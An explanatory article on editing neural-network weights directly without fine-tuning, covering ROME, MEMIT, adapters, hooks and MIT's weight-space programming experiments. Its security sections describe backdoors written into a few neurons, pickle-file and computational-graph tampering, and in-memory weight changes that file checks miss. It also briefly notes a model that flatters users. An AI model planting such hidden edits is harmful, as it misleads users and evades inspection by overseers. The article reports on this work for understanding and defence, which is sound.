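# Parasitic code that changes a neural network's weights without fine-tuning: demonstrations and security risks

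## Weights, fine-tuning and the meaning of parasitic code

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends more on a large collection of numbers, called weights, than on its written instructions. Developers normally set the weights by training, which means running the network on many examples while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Parasitic code is a small piece of added code, or a small set of values written by code, that relies on the computation of an already trained network (the host model) and changes the host's weights or behaviour without a standard retraining run. The term does not imply malice, because the same operation can be used to repair a model or to sabotage it.

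Such changes drew wide attention in November 2026, when Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators described weight-space programming, as Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reported. In weight-space programming, a language model reads and edits another network's weights directly. The underlying idea of writing a weight instead of training it is several years older and needs only a little algebra.

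### Weights and training

The neuron is the smallest working part of a network. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products (usually with a constant called the bias) and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Suppose a neuron with this function has weights 2 and −4 and no bias. Inputs of 3 and 1 give a sum of 2, so the neuron outputs 2. Inputs of 1 and 1 give −2, so it outputs zero. The weights therefore determine which inputs make the neuron active.

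A layer is a group of neurons that work on the same inputs. Its weights form a matrix W with one row per neuron, so the layer's sums for an input vector x are the product Wx. A large language model chains dozens of layers and contains billions of weights. Its developer stores these weights in one or more files called a checkpoint. Anyone who can modify those files may be able to change how the model behaves, as TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* points out.

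Training starts from a measure of error, the loss L. For each weight w the algorithm works out the gradient, meaning how fast the loss would rise if w increased slightly, and then moves w the other way:

w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number, the learning rate. Suppose a neuron has a single weight, w = 1, and should turn an input of 2 into an output of 6. The squared error is (2w − 6)², which is 16, and the gradient is 4(2w − 6), which is −16. With η = 0.05, the first step moves w to 1.8 and the second to 2.28. Further steps of this process, called gradient descent, bring w closer and closer to 3. In a real network, each step slightly adjusts a vast number of weights at once.

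Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a model that has already been trained. A developer supplies new examples, such as medical questions, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. Some variants use fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, but these also rely on gradient descent.

In the one-weight example, anyone who knows that the neuron should triple its input can skip all of this and write 3 into the file. This shortcut is hard in a large model because it requires knowing which numbers to write and where.

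### The residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. A series of blocks then processes these vectors. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

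Neither kind of layer overwrites the vector it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a running vector, the residual stream, from which every layer reads and to which every layer adds its result. After L blocks the vector at a given position is a plain sum:

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + … + a_L) + (m_1 + … + m_L)

where h_0 is the token's initial vector, each a is the output of an attention layer and each m the output of an MLP. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector at the end of the text into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores fix the probabilities of the next token.

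Because the sum is a sum, one layer can tip it. Imagine a stream with only two entries, the first of which serves as the score for "Seattle" and the second as the score for "Paris". One MLP contributes (1,0) and everything else together contributes (1,1). The total is (2,1), so "Seattle" is the likelier next token. If the MLP contributed (0,2) instead, the total would be (1,3) and "Paris" would win. (In a real model the later layers also read what the MLP wrote, and they may amplify the change or cancel it.)

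### Writing a weight change directly

So the problem becomes one of making a chosen layer give a chosen output for a chosen input. Call the input k, for key, and the desired output v, for value. The simplest solution is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The layer currently outputs Wk, so v − Wk is the correction needed. Multiplying that column by the row kᵀ produces a matrix of the same shape as W, and the divisor kᵀk is the squared length of k. The change is called a rank-one edit because a matrix formed by multiplying one column by one row is known as "rank-one".

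Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which has rows (1,0) and (0,1) and returns every input unchanged. Let k = (1,0) and v = (0,2), the two vectors from the Seattle example.

- The present output is Wk = (1,0), so the correction v − Wk is (−1,2).
- The squared length kᵀk is 1.
- The column (−1,2) times the row (1,0) gives a matrix with rows (−1,0) and (2,0).
- Adding this to W gives W′ with rows (0,0) and (2,1).

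W′ sends (1,0) to (0,2), as required, and still sends (0,1) to (0,1). Computing W′ took no training examples, loss function or repeated steps.

The edit also changes the outputs for other inputs that overlap with k. The same formula shows that the output for any input x shifts by (v − Wk) multiplied by kᵀx/kᵀk, which measures how far x overlaps with k. The input (0,1) is at a right angle to k, so its output does not change. The input (1,1) overlaps with k, and its output moves from (1,1) to (0,3). In a language model, related subjects have related vectors, so an edit to a fact about the Space Needle could also change the model's output about other landmarks.

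### ROME and MEMIT

Two methods from 2022 used this algebra to edit facts. The first is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The researchers first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. They ran the model on a factual prompt, then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name. They then restored single internal vectors to their clean values to see which ones brought back the correct answer. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise cut the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect, so the researchers edited those MLPs.

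Their formula adds one ingredient to the rank-one edit:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the inputs that the layer ordinarily receives. When C is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the simple one. Otherwise it reduces the edit's side effects on common inputs. If the toy layer's ordinary inputs are (1,0) and (1,1), then C has rows (2,1) and (1,1), and the edited matrix has rows (0,1) and (2,−1). This matrix sends (1,0) to (0,2) as before, but leaves the output for (1,1) unchanged. The side effect is instead on the output for (0,1), which the layer seldom receives.

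To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes k from the activity inside the chosen MLP at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over texts with different random openings. It finds v by gradient descent, adjusting the MLP's output vector until the model predicts "Paris". ROME uses gradient descent only to find this target vector, and the formula then writes the weights in a single step. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) likewise distinguishes retraining a model from computing an update for it.

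Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 deliberately false facts. After an edit, the model almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96.4% of reworded prompts. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, which should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the same facts reduced this share to 40.4%. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris does not learn that a landmark of Paris is the Space Needle, because it stores the two directions separately. Fifteen human judges found the text of ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than that of models fine-tuned under a limit on how far each weight could move.

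ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced, solves for many keys and values together. If the columns of K hold the new keys and the columns of M their desired values, the change to a layer is

Δ = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where C again stands for the ordinary inputs, with a multiplier that sets how strongly the old associations count against the new. The relation to the simple edit is close. With a single key, and C equal to some number c times the identity, the formula becomes (v − Wk)kᵀ/(c + kᵀk): the same edit with a larger divisor, so that the layer's output moves only part of the way to v. MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers, layers 3 to 8 in the six-billion-weight model GPT-J, which it can do because their outputs simply add up in the residual stream.

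After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the version edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 96.7% of the prompts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, close to the unedited model's 27.0%. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, these figures were 21.0% and 0.9%. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT also increasingly disturbed other facts in GPT-J when edits were made one after another instead of in a batch, though the model forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

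Meng and colleagues developed ROME and MEMIT to understand where models store facts and to keep those facts current, not as parasitic code. But they warned in the ROME paper that people could also use direct editing to insert misinformation or bias.

### Where the word "parasitic" comes from

"Parasitic code" has no settled technical meaning. The term "parasitic" entered computing in 2001, when Albert-László Barabási and three colleagues at the University of Notre Dame described parasitic computing. Computers on the internet check each arriving packet of data against a checksum, a short number calculated from the packet's contents. Barabási's group broke a hard logic problem into small pieces and encoded candidate answers in packets, so that the checksum came out right only if the candidate was correct. A remote machine's reaction to a packet then showed whether the candidate was correct.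 The machine did this arithmetic for the group as part of its normal duties, without anyone breaking into it. The scheme saved no computation, since sending the packets took more than it gained.

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) applied the idea to neural networks in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* and called their attack a form of parasitic computing. They took six networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and made them count squares. The attacker places a small picture of squares in the middle of a frame of coloured pixels, gives the whole image to the network, and reads the first ten category labels as the numbers one to ten, so one kind of fish might mean "one square". Gradient descent finds the frame by adjusting only its pixels, which leaves the network's weights unchanged. The same frame works for every new picture. The reprogrammed networks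 counted correctly in 97.6% to 99.99% of cases, and with other frames they recognised handwritten digits with about 95% to 97.5% accuracy.

The attack depends on what the host has learned. With random weights instead of trained ones, five of the six networks reached only 10% to 45% accuracy on the digits. The attack worked about as well after the researchers scrambled the digits' pixels, so resemblance between digits and photographs does not explain its success. It also needs a non-linear host, because in a purely linear network the frame would add the same constant to the output for every picture and could not change how the network processes the picture itself.

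Adversarial reprogramming is the nearest precursor of parasitic code, but it adds a frame to each input and leaves the model unchanged. However, Elsayed and colleagues observe that the frame amounts to a bias in the network's first layer, so someone able to write such biases into the model could in principle get the same effect without a frame.

Later authors have used "parasite" and "parasitic" for different things. In *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2020) defend a network by adding "parasitic layers", which hardly alter its predictions but make it harder for a thief to reconstruct. In *Parasite Networks*, the parasite is a harmless small network that helps a larger one with a new task. The "model parasitic" attack in *Enjoy Without Payment* (2026) is malicious, but it poisons the data on which a victim fine-tunes a model, so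 it falls outside a definition that excludes standard retraining.

### Four places where parasitic code can act

Where parasitic code sits determines what it can do and what traces it leaves. It can act on the checkpoint by changing the stored weights before anyone runs the model, as a rank-one edit saved to disk does. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports another example, in which Microsoft researchers wrote a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, into fewer than ten rarely active neurons. Once the edit is in the file, the code that made it can be deleted, and every copy of the file carries the change.

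Code attached to a model can leave the original weights unchanged. Many model formats store the weights alongside a computational graph, which describes the model's operations and their order. The security company HiddenLayer compares this graph to the code in a compiled program, because anyone who edits the graph can specify instructions for the model to execute. Another example is a small side network that reads the host model's internal vectors and alters its output. Comparing the host's weights with the developer's copy would not detect either kind of code.

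A third way to change a model's weights is through the software that loads them. Some checkpoints use pickle, a Python format for saving objects that can contain executable instructions. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes how such instructions can alter the weights when a program opens the file. The program may therefore use altered weights even if those stored in the file are sound.

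Finally, code can change the weights in memory while the model runs. The weights are stored as numbers, and a process with enough access can overwrite some of them between answers. The checkpoint on disk stays intact, so checking that file won't reveal the change. Reloading the checkpoint undoes the change unless the intruding process is still running and makes it again.

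## Code and small modules attached to a trained model

The part attached to a host model may be ordinary code, a small network or an adapter. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes the model's behavior while its original weights stay fixed. These options differ in what remains after someone removes them and in the computing resources they use each time the model runs.

### DoubleAI's spliced code

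The most literal case of code placed inside a network comes from DoubleAI, an Israeli startup co-founded by Amnon Shashua (Globes, October 2026), which published *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* in 2026. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) attributes two techniques to DoubleAI, both of which rely on coding agents, language models that write and run programs. In the first, the agents use "ghost gradients" to splice Python modules into a network's architecture during training. In the second, they attach a wrapper at inference, when the model produces its answers. The wrapper includes a probe that reads the model's internal activations, and it can roll back without changing any weights.

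Yao's one-sentence description does not use the phrase "parasitic code", so it is not evidence that DoubleAI uses the phrase. It also gives no results and does not explain how ghost gradients work.

The splicing may not count as parasitic code in any case. The modules go in while the network trains, so gradient descent still sets the weights around them. The wrapper fits the definition better, since it alters the behaviour of a finished model. (Maxwell, which DoubleAI opened to early users in October 2026, is a different product. Globes describes it as an engine that modifies software while the software runs.)

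### Getting gradients past ordinary code

Ordinary code is awkward to train with because its output often changes in jumps. Suppose a network multiplies an input of 2 by a weight w = 1.2 and passes the result, 2.4, to a Python function that rounds it to 2. The correct answer is 3. A slightly larger weight gives 2.41, which still rounds to 2. The loss stays the same, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent does not change w.

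A common remedy, the straight-through estimator, uses the real function to compute the output but computes the gradient as if the function returned its input unchanged. In the example, the squared error is (2 − 3)² = 1, and the substitute gradient is 2 × (2 − 3) × 2 = −4. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight w rises to 1.4, the product becomes 2.8 and the function returns 3. A tiny change in w would not have reduced the loss, but this step reduced it to 0.

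Gradients can also bypass the code. If a function f reads a value h from the residual stream and adds its result back, the stream becomes h + f(h), whose derivative is 1 + f′(h). For a rounding function, f′(h) is zero almost everywhere, which leaves a derivative of 1. Layers before the code therefore still receive a gradient, but it carries no information about how to use the code better.

In both methods, training changes the weights of the surrounding network but not the code. The name "ghost gradient" would fit the fictitious gradient in the first method, but that does not show that DoubleAI uses this method. Removing such a module after training could do real damage, because the surrounding weights have adjusted to its output.

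### Rolling back an answer

A probe is a small classifier that turns an internal vector into a score. Suppose a probe has weights (−1, 2) and a threshold of 3. The vector (2, 1) scores 0, so the model continues generating. The vector (1, 3) scores 5, which is over the threshold, so a typical rollback wrapper would delete the last few tokens, return to a saved point and have the model generate again.

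A model that always picks the highest-scoring token will normally produce the same text from the same starting point, so for the second attempt the wrapper would also have to pick tokens at random, rule out the rejected ones or add an instruction.

The probe adds very little computation. With internal vectors of 4,096 entries, it needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while a large model needs billions. Retries add more. If the wrapper discards 100 tokens while producing a 500-token answer, the model has to generate 600. Once an operator removes the wrapper, the model behaves as it did before, so anyone who copies only the checkpoint gets a model without the wrapper's protection.

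### A small network beside the host

Computer-vision researchers attached small networks to fixed hosts before language models could write such code. In side-tuning, an early method, a small network S runs alongside the host H and the system blends their outputs, for instance as αH(x) + (1 − α)S(x), with α between 0 and 1. *Parasite Networks* instead connects the small network to several points along the host, so it can use features the host has already computed. The hosts are convolutional neural networks, which process an image by applying the same small filters across it.

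The proposed use is transfer learning, or adapting a model to a new task, when computing resources are scarce. Training adjusts only the parasite's weights. In tests on VTAB-1K, a collection of image tasks with 1,000 training examples each, the parasite had far fewer weights to train than side-tuning did. It also outperformed visual prompt tuning, which leaves the host fixed and trains a few added inputs, similar to the frame in adversarial reprogramming.

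Disconnecting the parasite restores the original host exactly but removes the ability to do the new task. While the parasite is connected, both it and the host must run every time, because the parasite needs the host's features. *Parasite Networks* reports that the speed was still competitive.

The host also limits what an attached part can learn. Yao proves this for the simplest kind of part, a linear layer that works on fixed features. Let each row of a matrix Φ hold the host's features for one example, plus a constant 1, and let Y hold the outputs that the layer should give. However the developer chooses the layer's weights, the squared error cannot fall below

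‖(I − Π)Y‖²

where Π is the projection that keeps only the part of Y that weighted sums of the features can reproduce.

In a small example, two features a and b are each 0 or 1, and the target is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The best weighted sum outputs 0.5 in all four cases, for a total squared error of 1. If the host also supplies the product ab, then a + b − 2ab equals the target in all four cases.

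Yao tested a harder version of this task, in which the answer depends on three distant patches of an image. A linear layer on the fixed features of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, reached 49.1% accuracy, which is no better than chance. The same kind of layer on ViT-Small, whose attention layers combine information across the whole image, reached 100%. Full fine-tuning solved the task in both networks. A parasite with non-linear neurons can compute more than a linear layer can, because it could compute the product ab itself from a and b. But if its only input is the host's features, it can't recover information that the host has discarded.

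### Adapters and compiled specifications

An adapter works inside the host's existing layers. In the common low-rank form, a layer that used to compute Wx computes

Wx + B(Ax)

where W stays fixed and A and B are small added matrices. If the layer has 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, W contains 1,048,576 weights. An A that reduces the input to eight numbers and a B that expands them again contain 16,384 weights together, about 1.6% as many.

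The rank-one edit in the Seattle example has the same form, with B as the column (−1,2) and A as the row (1,0). A developer can store these four numbers separately as an adapter and delete them to restore the host. Adding the product BA to W instead makes them a weight edit, and undoing it requires either the four numbers or a copy of the original W. The two versions give the same outputs apart from rounding, but the separate adapter needs a little extra arithmetic per token. Only the merged version shows up in a comparison with the original weights.

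In *Program-as-Weights* (July 2026), a language model with 4 billion weights produces the adapter. This model works like a compiler: it takes a written specification of a task and turns it into an adapter for a host with 0.6 billion weights, whose own weights stay fixed. (In WeightCode, another system from 2026, a language model writes programs that edit the host's weights.)

The larger model is needed only once per specification, and each later run uses only the small host, which has 0.6 billion weights, and its adapter. The alternative is to prompt a general model with the specification. A general model with 32 billion weights is about 53 times as large as the host, so it needs far more memory and arithmetic for each token. Compiling therefore makes most sense for a narrow task that recurs often, since a single request would hardly justify the extra step. Without the adapter, the host is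 again a general model.

### Hooks that read or steer activations

Software that runs language models can also give other code access to their internal vectors, called activations. A hook is a function that the software calls whenever a chosen layer produces its output. IBM's vLLM-Hook provides hooks for vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, and lets users read the activations or change them to steer the model.

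A hook that only reads does not change the model's answer, and the main resource it uses is storage. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, saving one vector per layer at two bytes per entry takes about 0.26 megabytes per token, or 262 megabytes for a 1,000-token exchange.

Steering usually means adding a vector to the residual stream. In the Seattle example, a hook that adds (0,2) changes the stream from (2,1) to (2,3), so "Paris" scores highest. The addition takes almost no time. The rank-one edit responded to a particular key, but a hook that adds the same vector everywhere also makes "Paris" more likely in answers about every other city. A developer who wants a narrower effect has to write a condition into the hook.

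Switching off the hook ends the steering immediately because the model's weights have not changed. However, text that the steered model has already written stays in the conversation and can influence later answers.

### Moving a wrapper's work into the weights

Yao directly compares an external wrapper with a weight edit that does a similar job. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer and mark its end with a special marker. Some repeat themselves and use up their token limit before they reach an answer. One existing remedy, budget forcing, is a wrapper that cuts off the working at a set point and reserves the remaining tokens for the answer. Yao instead changes only the row of the unembedding matrix that produces the marker's score.

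If that row is w and the internal vector is h, the marker's score is w·h. Adding a multiple γ of some direction d to the row makes the score

w·h + γ(d·h)

A hook could add the same quantity at every step. If the quantity is instead built into w, the model's normal computation includes it, so the edit adds no computation per token.

The hard part is choosing d. Yao takes eight practice solutions and collects the internal vectors from the early working, from the repetitive stretches and from the text after the final answer. The method then looks for the d that maximises

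(dᵀΔ)² / (dᵀAd), subject to Qᵀd = 0

Here Δ is the average repetitive vector minus the average of the others, A describes how much the vectors ordinarily vary, and the columns of Q span the protected averages, which the edit should leave alone. Suppose the only protected average is (1,0) and the repetitive average is (3,2). The constraint requires d to be perpendicular to (1,0), so d = (0,1). With γ = 2, the marker's score rises by 4 in the repetitive state and does not change in the protected one.

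Yao applied the edit to a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion weights and tested it on 164 programming problems, with a limit of about 1,000 tokens per problem. The practice solutions were all in mathematics.

- The unedited model solved 33.5% of the problems.
- The best version of budget forcing solved 69.5%.
- The edited model solved 84.2%, with 23% fewer tokens than budget forcing.
- A similar edit without the protective constraint solved only 25.6%, which is worse than no edit.

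The wrapper did better when the token limit was higher. On 500 competition mathematics problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, budget forcing reached 80.2% accuracy and the edited model reached 66.2%, although budget forcing used 2.6 times as many tokens. The edited model's accuracy had levelled off at a limit of about 2,000 tokens.

The 84.2% was also partly due to a favourable set of practice solutions. When Yao repeated the procedure with five different sets of eight solutions, accuracy on the programming problems averaged 58.7%, with a standard deviation of 23.9 points. Two of the five sets failed the validation test that follows each edit, and the other three averaged 75.4%.

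An edit in the weights is easier to move between programs than a hook. Yao computed the edit in Hugging Face's software and loaded it into vLLM without recalculating anything. The edit raised accuracy there on 1,319 school-level mathematics problems from 25.7% to 87.9%, again with about 1,000 tokens per problem. But the method needs a suitable row to edit. GLM-Z1-9B, another reasoning model, splits the marker into three ordinary tokens, so no single row controls it. An edit to the token at the start of the marker improved results on one mathematics test but shortened the model's other answers, and it failed the validation step.

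A mistake in the weights also lasts longer than one in a hook, which an operator can switch off. In one trial, Yao set d to the plain difference between the average vectors, as some steering hooks do, and wrote it into the row. Accuracy on 128 mathematics problems fell from 12.5% to zero because every answer ended in a loop. To make faulty edits reversible, Yao's procedure saves the original weights before each edit, tests the edited model on the target task and on abilities it should keep, and restores the saved weights if the model fails either test.

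## Repairing a model by rewriting a few of its weights

Yao stopped a reasoning model from repeating itself by editing the row of weights that scores its end-of-reasoning marker. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, fixed a similar fault in a much smaller model by changing weights in two of its middle layers. This repair is the best-known result in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post that Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published on 2 November 2026. The post describes eight experiments in which Astra read, edited or wrote the weights of other networks. According to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*, the researchers also released their logs, which contain the prompts, Astra's replies, the code it ran, the test results and the edited networks.

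### What Astra received

The amount of help Astra received varied widely between experiments. With small game-playing networks, it got the weights as rows of numbers and a question in plain English, and it could not run code. But Ahmed (2026) notes in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that the prompts explained what each group of inputs represented, such as obstacles or rewards.

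A language model has too many weights to paste into a prompt, so Astra worked on the repair in a Python environment where it could load the model's weights, do calculations on them and change them. It could also test the model on practice problems from the training portions of GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Takehi and colleagues limited these tests to 10, 25 or 50 "forward passes". In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) explains that each forward pass here covered a whole batch of problems, 64 on average, although the term normally means one run of a network from input to output.

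Astra used no gradient descent, but it got feedback because it could see how the original and edited models answered the practice problems. Kundu notes that the post does not mention giving Astra the internal vectors behind those answers.

### From diagnosis to edit

The faulty model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, an Alibaba language model with about 0.8 billion weights. In its thinking mode, which makes it a reasoning model, it often gets stuck reconsidering the same steps until it reaches the limit of 32,768 tokens. Of its first 96 answers, 85 hit this limit, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*.

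Astra traced the loops to a direction in the residual stream. A direction here is a fixed pattern of values across the stream's 1,024 entries, and a vector can contain more or less of it. The MLPs in layers 15 and 19 were adding this pattern to the stream.

Each of these MLPs has 3,584 neurons, and its last weight matrix has one column of 1,024 weights for each neuron. The column determines what the neuron adds to the stream when active. Astra changed 64 columns in each of the two layers, for a total of 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or about 0.016% of the model. The successful session lasted about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business site Инк.

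Takehi and colleagues then tested the edited models on three benchmarks. MATH-500 contains 500 competition mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. The third was the test portion of GSM8K. Kundu lists the results, all in per cent:

| Measure | Before the edit | 10-pass edit | 25-pass edit | 50-pass edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 score | 7.9 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 48.1 |
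| GSM8K score | 13.8 | 25.7 | 25.1 | 67.1 |
| IFEval score | 21.0 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 33.1 |

Only the edit from the 50-pass run stopped most of the loops. Each budget had only one run, so the extra practice may have helped, or Astra may have found a better approach by chance.

### Removing a direction, or reversing it

Suppose that part of what a layer writes lies along an unwanted direction u, where u has length 1. The following formula changes how much of u the layer writes:

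W′ = W − a · u uᵀW

The row uᵀW gives the component of each column of W along u, and a sets how much of that component to subtract, with a = 1 removing all of it.

Let W be the identity matrix and let u = (0.6, 0.8), whose squared length is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The matrix uuᵀ has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Subtracting it from W gives W′ with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). The input u now produces the output (0, 0). The input (0.8, −0.6) is at a right angle to u, so its output does not change. The input (1, 0) lies partly along u, and its output changes from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), which has no part along u because 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.

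This is a rank-one edit, like ROME's. ROME sets the layer's output for a chosen input, whereas this edit removes one component from the output for every input.

Astra's edit has the same form, but with a = 6. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the repaired model Takehi had published with the original and found that the formula W − 6uuᵀW matched the change to the 64 columns in each layer almost exactly. In the example above, a = 6 would turn the input u into −5u, which is (−3, −4). Astra therefore reversed these neurons' contribution along u and made it five times as large, rather than removing it.

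One possible reason is that the 64 neurons are a small part of the network, and other neurons can also write along u. If the 64 neurons contributed 1 unit along u and the rest of the network contributed 5, removing the 64 neurons' share would leave 5 units, but multiplying it by −5 would bring the total to zero.

Syed's measurements are consistent with this. On looping text, the overlap between the stream and u at layer 15 fell from about 0.21 to 0.065 after the edit, on a scale from −1 to 1. The 64 neurons also write 40% to 56% more along u in looping text than in answers that finish, so the correction is larger when the model is looping.

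### Why the repaired model scored higher

Before the edit, the model ran out of tokens on 93% of its MATH-500 answers. Afterwards, it finished about two-thirds of them within the token limit. The benchmark gives no credit for reasoning without a final answer, so finishing more often can raise the score a lot even if the model's knowledge of mathematics stays the same.

Syed's tests give direct evidence that Qwen could already solve many of these problems. With thinking mode off, the unedited model solved 41.0% of MATH-500 and 55.5% of GSM8K, and the repaired model solved 37.2% and 57.3%. An edit that added mathematical knowledge should have raised these scores too, but they stayed about the same.

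The repair made long reasoning useful. When Syed ran the repaired model in thinking mode, it finished its reasoning in 67.8% of cases and was right in 76.8% of those. It therefore answered 52.1% of all questions correctly, 11 points more than the unedited model with thinking off. Syed suggests that the edit may also improve the reasoning itself, but nobody has separated that effect from the benefit of finishing.

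The repaired model's median answer still used 23,000 tokens, and only 6.7% of its answers were both finished and correct within 4,096 tokens.

The starting score of 7.9% also depends on the settings. Takehi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. A higher temperature makes loops less likely. Kundu found that the unedited model scored 19.6% with the settings that Qwen's developers recommend for general text, which include a temperature of 1.0. The model's standard prompt template switches thinking off, so someone who uses the model with its default settings may never see the fault.

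### A model without loops to remove

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to improve Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that seldom loops, with only 8.5% of its answers reaching the token limit. It scored 6.8% on MATH-500 before any edit, and 7.0%, 7.6%, 7.7% and 7.0% after runs with 5, 10, 25 and 50 forward passes. None of these gains was significant. Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from a single local fault that an edit could correct, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026).

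Kundu got a similar result with Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. Claude's edit changed Gemma's score by −0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 0.2.

These results support the simpler explanation of the Qwen repair, that Astra removed an obstacle to abilities the model already had. They do not prove that a weight edit can never improve a model's reasoning, because Gemma has about a third as many weights as Qwen and differs from it in other ways. Hindustan Times reported speculation that a future AI could improve itself by changing its own weights, but noted that the models Astra repaired are thousands of times smaller than Astra.

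### Other edits that stop the same loops

Kundu also repeated the Qwen repair with Claude. The prompt did not mention loops or say which layers to look at, but the practice tool gave Claude the average internal vectors for finished and unfinished answers, which Astra may not have had. Claude raised the model's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 51.4% with 10 forward passes, 55.2% with 25 and 58.1% with 50.

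Claude made its changes at the end of the network and left layers 15 and 19 as they were. It adjusted the scores for the word "Wait" and for the marker that ends the reasoning. It also scaled the last normalisation step, which multiplies every token's score by the same number. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 88% and 12%. Halving the scores changes these to about 73% and 27%, so the software picks the less likely token more often, as it would at a higher temperature.

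Kundu found that this scaling alone raised the MATH-500 score to between 20.9% and 22.1% and accounted for nearly all of the improvement on IFEval. Most of the gain in mathematics, though, required the other changes. A user could get much the same effect as the scaling by raising the temperature, without changing any weights.

In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) made a third, much smaller edit, changing 1,023 weights in a single column of Qwen's last MLP. They chose the change by contrasting text in which the model reconsiders its work with text in which it moves forward. Syed reports that the edit raised the MATH-500 score by 29.45 points. For IFEval, Hu and colleagues edited an attention layer using the direction formula with a = 7, which again reverses the direction instead of removing it.

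So an edit at any of at least three places in the network can stop the loops. Astra found one of them, but its success does not show that the fault was only in layers 15 and 19. It also does not show how well Astra understood the network, since a useful edit can come from search, as Ahmed observes.

### Repairing a controller

Repairing a driving controller required less information. The controller was a small network that drove a simulated car into a ramp, where it stalled. Astra received the network's weights and changed 3.5% of them, about 6,000 out of 171,664, in a single reply. The edited network succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

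Astra added a separate path through a few neurons in each layer. This path controls the car at the ramp and switches off once the car has cleared it. The original network then drives as before.

Kundu tried a similar repair on a simulated car that has to climb a hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must rock back and forth to gather speed. Kundu deliberately trained a network that always pushed to the right and never reached the top. Claude turned one of its neurons into a detector for the direction of motion by making it compute

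tanh(1000v)

where v is the car's velocity and tanh is a function whose output always lies between −1 and 1. At v = 0.01 the result is almost exactly 1, and at v = −0.01 it is almost exactly −1. The following weights use this signal to push the car whichever way it is already moving.

Claude's best edit changed 1.5% of the weights and raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. The trained neurons stayed in the network, but the new signal was strong enough to override them. The other four attempts cut off the trained neurons and did almost as well. On a harder task, landing a spacecraft between two flags, the best edit changed 19.2% of the weights and succeeded in 85.6% of runs. On this task, Claude rebuilt a well-known hand-written controller from memory.

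Kundu concludes that most of these edits installed a different controller inside the network rather than repairing what it had learned. This matters to anyone who inspects a changed model, because an edit may improve performance by bypassing the original computation.

### Reading networks and writing new ones

In the remaining MIT experiments, Astra named the game that each of four networks played (Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway) without a list to choose from. It also identified which shape each of three image generators produced and which language each of three small text models had learned. For the text models, it could analyse the weights in Python. Astra couldn't tell which of two versions of Gemma flattered users by agreeing with their suggestions until it could also see which words the models attended to.

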